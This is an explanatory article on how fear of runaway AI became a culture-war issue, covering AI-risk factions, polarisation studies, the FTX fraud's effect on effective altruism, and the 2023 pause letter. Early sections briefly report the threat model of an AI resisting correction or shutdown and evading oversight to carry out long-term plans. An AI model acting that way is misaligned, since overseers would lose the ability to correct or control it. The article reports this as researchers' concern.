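# How fear of runaway AI became a culture-war issue in Silicon Valley

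## The worry about runaway AI and the groups that argue over it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. For two decades, a small number of programmers, philosophers and computer scientists argued about the idea, much of that time on mailing lists and web forums. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, the idea spread to newspapers, legislatures and company boardrooms, where it met opposition. By 2026, people in Silicon Valley and parts of Washington treated a person's opinion on the subject as a clue to whose side that person was on. AI safety is research and advocacy meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of control. Much of the quarrel is about the people who do this work and those who fund it.

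### The worry

The leading AI companies say they want to build systems more capable than people at most intellectual work. Engineers train such a system on large amounts of data and reward good results, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The system's aims are a by-product of this training, and nobody can yet set or identify them with confidence. Researchers call making a system's aims match human interests "alignment". People worried about runaway AI say the methods behind ChatGPT have made alignment harder, according to *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, a report by NPR's Martin Kaste on The Public's Radio.

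A capable system with slightly wrong aims would have a reason to resist correction, since it could no longer pursue those aims if its operators switched it off or retrained it. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, an international scientific review of AI risks describes loss of control as systems operating outside anyone's control, which may happen if they learn to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

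In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued that an off switch is fine for many simple machines but fails in two situations. Food distribution, for example, might depend on an AI system so heavily that no government could accept the harm of shutting it down, or the system might act to prevent the shutdown. Critch and Krueger also wrote that the systems of 2020 posed no existential risk, but that a later system might pose one without reaching human-level intelligence.

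People who accept this reasoning disagree widely about how likely catastrophe is. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Kaste that time is running out. Others put the danger at a few per cent, and many AI researchers dismiss it. Insiders compare their estimates of the probability that AI will lead to catastrophe, which they half-jokingly call p(doom).

### The groups

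Journalists have often described a fight between two camps. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* (2024) explained a boardroom crisis at OpenAI as a clash between "doomers", who believe AI could destroy humanity, and accelerationists. ("Doomer" is a mocking name for people who warn of existential risk from AI, though some of them have adopted it.)

The dispute over AI risk has more than two sides, as one public debate showed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. A listener who wrote the forum post *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* found LeCun and Mitchell both persuasive but could not reconcile their arguments. They opposed the same position for very different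 reasons (LeCun's was that he expected enormous benefits from AI), and the listener concluded that the debate had three sides.

The rationalists, the oldest group in the dispute, began as enthusiasts for AI. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* starts the story around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists. (Justen works at a journalism centre that takes money from the largest funder linked to effective altruism, and discloses it.) Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined the list as a teenager, wrote around 1998 that his purpose in life was "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible", meaning the point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses our own. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to design a benevolent AI. He never found an answer that satisfied him, and he now wants AI development to stop. His blog grew into LessWrong, a forum about clear thinking and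 cognitive bias. The people around it, who call themselves rationalists, worked out many of the arguments about AI risk.

They also helped start the industry they warn about. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had been on the Extropian list. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who put money into DeepMind within weeks.

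Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that came out of Oxford philosophy and uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and time can do the most good. At first, that meant giving to people in extreme poverty. Many effective altruists then took up longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Extinction would wipe out that future, so preventing it became a higher priority for them. By 2019, Justen writes, the movement's leading thinkers regarded rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the next century. The main funder associated with EA is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, published a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 but later decided that the danger deserved serious attention. Rationalists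 and effective altruists share many members and ideas, but they still attack each other online.

Much of that fighting is about the safety researchers who work inside AI companies. Seven senior OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. People close to Yudkowsky call Anthropic hypocritical for building the technology it warns about. Those closer to Coefficient Giving tend to think that only a company at the frontier can do the necessary research, push its rivals to adopt better practices and warn credibly about the dangers. Some safety staff at Anthropic have published their doubts about working at such a company. Since 2023, prominent scientists from outside both movements, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, have joined the safety camp, so "AI safety" and "effective altruism" no longer refer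 to the same people, if they ever did.

Accelerationists argue for faster AI development with few restraints. Their best-known movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), took its name in 2022 as a play on effective altruism and drew its doctrine from thermodynamics. Investors such as Marc Andreessen spread milder versions. Accelerationists say that people will die during delays whom better technology would have saved. They also say that safety rules invite regulatory capture, in which a company or industry shapes rules for its own benefit, for example to burden smaller rivals. Justen thinks that fewer people use the e/acc name now than in 2024 and that its outlook has passed to the "Tech Right", the technology investors and officials around Donald Trump.

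Another group rejects predictions of both doom and abundance. Research on fairness and bias in AI became a field in the mid-2010s, after studies found racial bias in facial recognition and in tools used for prison sentencing. Timnit Gebru, who studied bias at Google until her bitterly disputed exit in 2020, is a leading figure. These critics want attention on present harms such as discrimination, the exploitation of data workers and AI's energy use, and they ask why speculation about extinction gets so much of it. They also tend to dislike AI products far more than people who fear that AI may end the world do. Justen describes the typical safety advocate as someone who is broadly in favour of technology and enjoys riding in a driverless Waymo.

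Another group is the populists hostile to the technology companies, who come from both the right and the left. On the right, Steve Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene distrust Silicon Valley and worry about jobs, children and religious life. On the left are the activists whom Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, calls AI populists in *The AI Factions*. She separates them from every other faction because they start from the question of who has power and make no particular prediction about AI. Their main tactic is a campaign for a moratorium on new data centres.

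Observers count the factions differently. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) found several within the technology industry alone. A few months later, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) counted three, and Gage's guide, which she still updates, has six. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a reprint of a 2023 Washington Post guide, described the subgroups as fluid and noted that insiders sometimes disagree on basic definitions.

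### What makes a culture-war issue

A culture-war issue is a question on which people take sides by group identity more than by weighing the particular claims. Fierce disagreement is not enough, since experts can disagree fiercely about a forecast. Three signs distinguish the one from the other:

- Positions predict party or tribe. If someone's view of AI risk lets a stranger guess how they vote, which investors they admire or what they think of effective altruism, the view is working as a badge.
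- People attack their opponents' motives in place of their claims. Asking who paid for a study is reasonable. The sign is present when the critic names the funder and never gets to the study.
- Labels stand in for arguments. "Doomer" does this work for one side. So does "decel", short for "decelerationist", an e/acc insult for anyone who wants AI slowed or regulated. Critics on the left have the acronym TESCREAL, which bundles rationalism, EA, longtermism and four other ideologies together.

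All three come in degrees, and an episode can show one without the others. The word "tribe" matters in the first because party alone would miss many of the divisions over AI. Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 18* that AI divides both American parties internally. Bannon, for example, has been on the same side of an AI bill as the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren.

The groups also disagree about what "safety" means, so two people can both demand "safe AI" and want opposite laws. The word once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared it to "election integrity", a phrase that everyone endorses but each side defines differently. According to Gage's guide, it means preventing extinction to the safety camp, preventing discrimination to the ethics critics, protecting children to Trump's populist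 base, and disguised regulatory capture to the Tech Right.

Polarisation among politicians, executives and commentators (elite polarisation) can exist without much polarisation among the general public (mass polarisation), and vice versa. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy because AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. They found that people knew little about AI and were widely pessimistic about it. Elected officials had not all taken sides either. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 American states and followed debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early AI policymaking looked bipartisan, and they set out to identify what could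 make it partisan.

Journalists take part in this through frames, the storylines they use to explain what the problem is, who caused it and what follows. A reporter can present the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major EA donor, as one man's crime or as the natural result of a moral philosophy. If an AI company asks the government for licensing rules, a reporter can describe it as a firm frightened by its own product or as an incumbent shutting out competitors. The facts may be identical in both versions, but the frame affects whom readers blame and therefore which remedy seems obvious to them.

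### An early warning, and a study of what people disagree about

Critch and Krueger worried in 2020 that people might lose the ability to discuss existential risk from AI sensibly. They wrote that too many false alarms could discredit the subject, as could its association with science fiction. They also thought that arguments on either side might "someday" become tied to political ideologies, as beliefs about climate change already were to party affiliation, and that this would make discussion worse, a point they credited to an earlier paper. Politics could also distort what experts say. They cited research arguing that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. Critch and Krueger suggested watching whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their views honestly and whether public and expert opinion agree, but they had no technical research to propose that would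 help.

This short passage in a long technical report described a possibility without estimating how likely it was. The climate comparison is also imprecise, because American opinion on climate splits along party lines, while some of the most bitter early arguments about AI were among technologists who had read the same forums.

Evidence rarely settles a clash of values, so if the dispute over AI were about values, it might be hard to keep the sides from hardening into tribes. In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined what the dispute is about. They took nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Its interviews often last two or three hours, and its guests include many of the best-known people in AI. The researchers used language models to summarise what each guest said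 about the risks and effects of AI, then to break the guest's reasoning into a conclusion and its supporting premises. Two models did every step independently, and a third judged between them.

Each premise fell into one of five types: a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement. The method produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker, and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. They then looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences. They used the share of each premise type in the arguments as a baseline.

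| Type of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk concern causes and forecasts, and about a ninth concern values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what current systems can do. They disagree about how fast AI capabilities will advance and whether people could recover from a disaster. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures keeping pace, and imagines personal AI assistants that block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues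 that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, and that people might not get a second try after the first serious failure.

Arguments about jobs followed the same pattern, with forecasts playing an even larger part. Arguments about AI companions leaned more towards values and definitions, such as what counts as a real relationship, but that sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

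Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented and accepted 196 without reservation. In an earlier check, on output from November 2025, one or both reviewers had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments and said that the models had missed some. The later check reused the same thirty summaries. Values are also the hardest thing to identify in a transcript, because speakers tend to take them for granted. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises from context, so the analysis may have missed some moral conflict. However, Koçak and colleagues point to a separate project in which opposing experts spent months in structured argument. It also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and their views converged little.

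The bigger limitation is the choice of podcast. A guest with three hours and a patient interviewer has good reason to give arguments, and the method recovers only arguments that people state or clearly imply. It cannot show why a guest holds an opinion, and it leaves out the anonymous accounts, lobbyists and campaign advertisements through which much of the fight takes place. Koçak and colleagues describe polarisation as the danger that disputes now based on forecasts and causes will turn into conflicts of identity and value. In their recordings, which run to March 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, such conflicts had not become the main source of disagreement.

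## The fall of FTX and effective altruism as a cautionary tale, 2022–2024

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run from the Bahamas, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's most famous donor and had recently begun funding AI safety research. Most people had never heard of the movement, and many first learned of it from coverage of the enormous fraud at FTX. Within about a year, journalists were using the term "effective altruism" to explain who was warning about AI.

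### From earning to give to prison

Bankman-Fried was the son of two Stanford law professors and grew up arguing about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most wellbeing. While studying physics at MIT, he met the philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders. MacAskill told him about "earning to give", the idea that some people do more good by taking a highly paid job and donating much of the money than by working for a charity. Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street with that plan, then left to found Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency. In 2019 he started FTX.

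Bankman-Fried explained why he started FTX in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022), a careers charity that grew out of EA. He had put the chance of any success at 20%, and nobody else at the company was as hopeful. But the big exchanges made a few billion dollars a year, so a one-in-five chance of joining them was worth hundreds of millions a year on average. This average, with each outcome weighted by its probability, is the expected value of a choice. Bankman-Fried thought that people trying to do good should choose the option with the highest expected value, even if it was unlikely to succeed. A millionaire gains little from a second million, but he thought a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running out of good things to fund.

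By early 2022 Bankman-Fried said he had given away between $50 million and $100 million. That February his foundation opened the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grant-maker led by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, with MacAskill as an unpaid adviser. It had committed about $132 million by the summer. AI was one of its main interests. FTX gave $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and in September the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could greatly change its staff's minds about the danger. The staff put the chance of catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if anyone built human-level AI by 2070. Alameda also invested $500 million in Anthropic. But when the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried where he would give his next million dollars, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), he offered two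 ideas, both about pandemics.

In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda's balance sheet relied heavily on a token FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them because Alameda had spent the money. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* (2024), Bankman-Fried had told colleagues to change FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw almost unlimited sums. He had assured customers that their money was safe and kept separate. Prosecutors said he stole more than $8 billion and used it for investments, property, loan repayments and donations to politicians of both parties. The Future Fund's entire staff resigned.

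A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy a year later. On 28 March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison, half of what prosecutors had sought, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024). Kaplan also ordered him to forfeit more than $11 billion.

Bankman-Fried still says he is innocent and FTX was solvent. Most customers got their money back, partly because Alameda's Anthropic shares had soared. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) put the payments on accepted customer claims at 105% of their value. But the claims were valued at cryptocurrency prices on the day of the bankruptcy, so customers missed the later rise.

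None of this has helped Bankman-Fried in court. Molly White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* recounts that at the sentencing, Judge Kaplan compared him to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter sentence for paying some of it back. Kaplan denied him a new trial in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). On 12 June an appeals court upheld the conviction, the sentence and the forfeiture. White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* reports that the judges held a later rise in the value of his investments irrelevant to whether he had committed fraud. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week. In September he asked the Supreme Court to decide whether evidence of victims' losses belonged in his trial and whether the forfeiture is constitutional, according to Law360's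 *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The government's response was due on 16 November, and as of late October the court had set no date for deciding whether to take the case.

### Before and after in the press

Before the collapse, interviewers treated Bankman-Fried's habits as signs of sincerity. Rob Wiblin, the host at 80,000 Hours, told listeners that Bankman-Fried was a vegan, slept on a beanbag at the office and still lived with roommates. Wiblin did not doubt that he would give his fortune away, since he plainly had no use for a yacht. When Wiblin asked what might persuade people who doubted the promises, Bankman-Fried suggested checking again in a year. Cowen announced his own interview on Marginal Revolution in *My Conversation with the excellent Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022). Sequoia Capital, an investor in FTX, commissioned a long profile titled "Sam Bankman-Fried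 Has a Savior Complex—And Maybe You Should Too", then removed it from its website when FTX fell.

FTX collapsed nine months after that conversation. Reporters then explained the fraud in several ways, often reusing the details that had charmed earlier interviewers.

Some presented Sam Bankman-Fried as a fraudster who had used a good cause as cover. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist with roots in EA, published her messages with him within days of the bankruptcy. She asked whether his support for regulation had been "pretty much just PR", and he said yes. When she asked whether the ethics had also been mostly a front, he said that was not all of it, but it was a lot. After the OpenAI boardroom crisis of November 2023, Molly White wrote in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that he had enjoyed a philanthropist's reputation without seeming to give away much of his wealth. His grants were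 small relative to a fortune that had run to tens of billions of dollars, but they were real, and FTX's bankruptcy estate later pursued recipients to get money back.

Others blamed the philosophy. White argued in the same essay that a person set on maximising their effectiveness can justify almost anything, even massive fraud, for the sake of future donations. The best support for this account came from Bankman-Fried's own side at his sentencing. His lawyer, Marc Mukasey, told the court that his client made decisions with "math in his head" and no malice in his heart. The prosecutor Nicolas Roos replied that such a man would do it again if the mathematics seemed to justify it, and Kaplan appeared to agree, according to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024). Kaplan kept returning to testimony by Caroline Ellison, Alameda's former chief executive and Bankman-Fried's former girlfriend, that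 he would accept a coin toss in which one side destroyed the world if the other made it at least twice as good. According to Fortune (2024), Bankman-Fried's devotion to expected value struck Kaplan more than anything else. In Blockworks' *SBF's ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence*, Kaplan described a man who would gamble civilisation for an "imperceptibly" better chance of a good result. But Kaplan also thought that Bankman-Fried wanted political power, and rejected the claim that he had meant to act altruistically.

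In March 2023, Charlotte Alter reported in Time that people who had worked with Bankman-Fried at Alameda began warning EA's leaders about him in 2018, and that MacAskill was among those warned. They called him dishonest and negligent, and objected to how he ran the firm. About half of Alameda's early staff had quit that spring. The warnings came before FTX existed, and the former colleagues told Alter that they had not foreseen a crime on this scale. Her reporting shows that senior people in EA had grounds to doubt his character and later took his money and vouched for him anyway, though it does not show that anyone in EA knew customers' money was missing.

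Other stories described a closed subculture. CoinDesk's Tracy Wang reported during the week of the collapse that a circle of about ten roommates, some of whom had dated each other, ran the business from a Bahamas penthouse. The 80,000 Hours interview had treated the roommates as evidence of thrift. In February 2023 Alter published seven women's accounts of misconduct in EA, ranging from harassment to assault, in a community where people's employers, housemates and lovers overlapped. A month later Ellen Huet's *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession*, in Bloomberg Businessweek, combined women's accounts of abuse among the rationalists with reports of psychotic breaks that some members attributed to the stress of expecting an AI apocalypse. These allegations are serious in their own right. They are also relevant to whether people in such a small social world could safely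 complain about someone powerful, which is at issue in the Alameda warnings too, but not to whether EA's ideas encourage fraud or whether AI is dangerous.

The broadest attack came on 27 March 2024, the day before the sentencing, when Wired published *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* by Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford. Wenar saw the fraud as a symptom of a hollow creed. He accused the movement's charity evaluators of advertising lives saved per dollar while giving much less prominence to the harm that aid can do, and he thought the numbers behind longtermism were closer to guesswork. The complaint about harm is partly answered by trials that compare deaths in villages with and without mosquito nets, which already count any deaths the nets cause but miss harms that nobody measured. No trial can test his complaint about longtermism, because it concerns the far future.

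### The double-or-nothing bet

Bankman-Fried had already discussed a bet like Ellison's coin flip in public. In the 2022 interview, Cowen asked him whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, caring only about the expected total and not how widely the results might vary. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of everything disappearing, and asked whether he would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths could not interact, since people from the first might otherwise have settled the second eventually. He never flatly agreed to keep playing forever, but he defended the idea when Cowen pressed him.

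Let the world's present value be 1. One round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, a gain of 2%. Every win doubles what is at stake, so the expected value after *n* rounds is 1.02ⁿ. The world survives only if every round is a win, which has probability 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything survives | Value if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
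| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 35 | 1 in 17 billion | 34 billion | 2.00 |

After 35 rounds, the expected value has doubled, but almost certainly nothing is left. The average is that high only because of one extremely unlikely outcome, in which the player wins every round and ends up with 34 billion Earths. Each additional round raises the expected value by 2%, so a strict maximiser never has a reason to stop. But the chance of surviving falls towards zero as the rounds continue, and a player who never stops is certain to lose everything.

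Cowen asked whether repeated gambles, as in the St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a bet with infinite expected value, would simply end in Bankman-Fried's nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that they might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence. He is right that the chance of this is above zero for any fixed number of rounds, but it is zero if the game never ends.

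Effective altruism as such does not endorse this bet. Bankman-Fried's conclusion assumes that a second Earth is worth exactly as much as the first and that only the expected total counts. Anyone who acted on it would also need to accept that one person may stake everybody's life without asking. Someone can give a tenth of their income to charities with good evidence behind them without agreeing to any of these claims.

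The movement did encourage a milder version. Wiblin told him that betting $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for someone who wanted to spend it on themselves, but "not so crazy" for an altruist. This makes some sense for one donor among thousands, because others will still fund the best projects if that donor goes broke. It makes less sense for a donor who supplies a large share of a cause's money. The best projects get funded first, so the second $10 billion does less good than the first, and a bankruptcy cuts off funding to people who have already hired staff because of a grant. Wiblin has since clarified his views on diminishing returns and risk aversion, according to the notes to 80,000 Hours' *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (2022). In Cowen's game the stake is the whole world, so no other donors would remain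 after a loss.

Bankman-Fried understood at least part of the implication. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2022, he said that people trying to help the world would be over-represented among the most successful "and maybe least successful".

A rule that rejects the bet without causing trouble elsewhere is surprisingly hard to state. Beckstead, whom Bankman-Fried hired to give away his money as head of the Future Fund, had worked on this problem with the philosopher Teruji Thomas. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* shows that every theory of risky choice has at least one of three bad features: it recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for a minute chance of something enormous; it allows turning down an enormous gain to avoid a minute increase in risk; or it ranks A above B and B above C, but not A above C. Bankman-Fried accepted the first with little visible discomfort,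 although Beckstead had published on its problems.

### Did effective altruism cause the fraud?

"EA led to the fraud" is a chain of claims, and people who accept one often take the rest for granted.

The evidence is mixed on whether Bankman-Fried believed in effective altruism. He chose his first career on its advice, and in 2016 he signed a pledge to give away part of his income. MacAskill, who had known him since 2012, said long after the trial that he had seemed thoughtful and deeply moral. Bankman-Fried's messages to Piper suggest otherwise. If he was only pretending to believe, EA gave him a reputation to hide behind but not a motive, so critics who call him both a con man and a true believer need to explain how he could be both. Both can be true, since people do sincerely support causes that also bring them power and admiration.

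Another claim is that EA's principles permit fraud for a good enough end. MacAskill denied this in *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), published within days of the collapse. He wrote that good aims "in no way" justify fraud and that anyone who thinks they are the exception is fooling themselves. He could point to earlier passages by himself and others, including a warning in his book *What We Owe the Future* that calculations that justify harm by its good consequences are almost never correct in practice. FTX fits that warning well, since the fraud destroyed the fortune that was supposed to fund the good.

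A rule that rests on calculation may not restrain someone who trusts his own calculation more. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian, that he did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted into that framework, and that the only rule that mattered to him was to maximise utility. She said this had made her more willing to lie and steal. Her testimony is the best evidence that a philosophy played a part in the crime. It concerns utilitarianism, which Bankman-Fried had absorbed at home before he met MacAskill, and which appeals to many effective altruists who do not think it permits theft. But MacAskill did not claim that the distinction between utilitarianism and effective altruism cleared the movement. He had heard people worry that someone would misuse EA's ideas and had thought it unlikely, and he now wrote that he had probably been wrong.

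Even if Bankman-Fried held beliefs that permitted fraud, they may not be why he committed it. Bernard Madoff committed fraud without a moral theory to justify it. Eugene Soltes, a Harvard business professor who interviewed dozens of convicted executives for *Why They Do It*, found that few had weighed the costs and benefits before they broke the law. Most had drifted into it with little thought for the victims. FTX's chaotic records are consistent with that kind of drift, but it can excuse him only so far. Kaplan found that Bankman-Fried lied on the stand when he said that he learned only in the autumn of 2022 that Alameda had spent customers' deposits. He knew what he was doing at least some of the time, but nobody has produced a calculation showing that he did it to fund future grants.

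Effective altruism bears some responsibility for FTX's existence. Effective altruists suggested Sam Bankman-Fried's career to him, and in its early days Alameda recruited staff and raised money among them. The movement is therefore part of the history of the crime, much as a business school is part of the history of the frauds its graduates commit. Blaming it for the crime would require more, such as teaching that encouraged fraud or leaders who ignored signs of it.

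Defenders say that professional investors also missed the warning signs, even though they stood to make or lose fortunes. In the comments on *A personal statement on FTX*, one person wrote that it was unfair to expect grant recipients to beat the market with less information. Another replied that MacAskill and the fund's advisers had direct knowledge of Bankman-Fried's character and his relations with the people around him, which investors lacked. The second argument is stronger, given what Alter reported four months later. An outside law firm hired by Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed several of EA's main organisations, found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures nonetheless agreed to pay FTX's estate about $26.8 million, roughly what it had received from FTX in 2022.

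MacAskill said little in public for most of the next year and a half. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), he explained that his lawyers had strongly opposed his speaking publicly, for reasons he did not fully understand, and that he had misjudged how long everything would take. He had drafted a post shortly after the collapse and considered going on podcasts to defend EA. He gave long interviews in April 2024, including Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024). By then, Alter, Huet, White and Wenar had all published, and Bankman-Fried had begun a 25-year sentence.

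One of those interviews was with the writer Sam Harris, who had also praised Bankman-Fried before the collapse. Neither man thought less of EA's principles because of FTX, according to a recap under AnonymousTurtle's *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF & EA* (2024). Harris compared dropping EA over Bankman-Fried to dropping vegetarianism because of what Hitler ate. The comparison works as a defence of the principles, since evidence about malaria nets does not change when a donor goes to jail. But it is a poor defence of EA organisations, because they had helped Bankman-Fried choose his career, taken his money and recommended him to their members.

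### From the fraud to the fear of AI

Nothing in the FTX case concerned AI, but the two subjects were easy to link because the Future Fund had paid for AI safety work and some of the people embarrassed by the collapse were among the best-known advocates of taking AI risk seriously. White linked them in a single essay. She began with Bankman-Fried and the ethics of earning to give, then wrote that "effective altruists" had become one synonym for AI safety advocates, or "AI doomers". She noted in a footnote that most people who care about responsible AI development are not effective altruists. Her main objection was that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the harm AI does now. She did not discuss whether a capable system might resist correction, so a reader could finish the essay thinking badly of people who fear this without having seen their argument.

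The case for existential risk from AI does not depend on FTX. It would be exactly as strong or weak if every grant the Future Fund made had come from stolen money. Yudkowsky was already working on the problem when Bankman-Fried was nine. Whether engineers can reliably set a system's aims is a technical question, and LeCun could dispute the danger just as well if FTX had never existed.

Some longtermists argue that even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs almost any other good, because the future could contain so many people. Readers who think Bankman-Fried's 34 billion Earths show a flaw in multiplying small probabilities by huge payoffs have reason to distrust that argument too. The objection is much weaker against people who put the danger from AI at 10% or 20%. At those odds, ordinary prudence is enough to justify caution, just as it is enough to keep someone off a plane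 with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. People who want to slow AI development are also refusing to play a version of Cowen's game. Someone who played it as Bankman-Fried would have would build the powerful system whenever the expected benefits outweighed the expected harms, however likely it was to kill everyone.

The collapse of FTX is better evidence about effective altruism's institutions than about its arguments on AI. Most people can't check a technical argument about AI, so they have to decide whom to trust, and a group's record with money and warnings is relevant to that. EA's record was poor. At the time of his interview with Cowen, Bankman-Fried was one of two donors whose wealth had persuaded many effective altruists that money was no longer their main constraint. The movement publicised him although some of its leaders had heard serious complaints about him. His fall left AI safety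 groups even more dependent on the other donor, Dustin Moskovitz, whose spending in Washington and in newsrooms soon attracted reporters' attention too. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether these groups would publish findings that their funder disliked, or notice problems with the next billionaire donor. People can answer these questions about how far to rely on EA-funded research by reading it and looking at how the grants work.

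The scandal was not tied to one political party. Bankman-Fried had been one of Joe Biden's largest donors, but he also gave to Republicans, and his critics could fault him for greed, arrogance or utopian philosophy. White and Wenar criticized billionaires and their theories. In September 2026, David Futrelle's essay *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, in the left-wing magazine The Nation, still ran under a photograph of the movement's "fraud-addled poster boy". The Trump administration attacked the movement from the right that same month.

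## The 2023 open letters and the objections from the left

Between March and May 2023, three short texts put the possibility of human extinction by AI on the front pages. When the first appeared, FTX had been bankrupt for about four months, and OpenAI had just released GPT-4, a much more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT. Some of the angriest critics were researchers who also wanted governments to regulate AI companies, but for harm the companies were already doing.

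### A pause, a shutdown and a single sentence

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark co-founded, dated the letter 22 March and released it a week later. Labs and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to pause. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that existing products could stay on the market and most AI research could continue. The letter asked whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization", but it also raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs. Its policy requests included watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm.

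More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) covered the letter, and the total later passed 31,000. The Future of Life Institute promoted signatories such as Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, but headline writers focused on Elon Musk. His foundation had given the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, and some readers suspected that companies losing the race wanted time to catch up. No leading lab paused, and Musk launched his own AI company in July.

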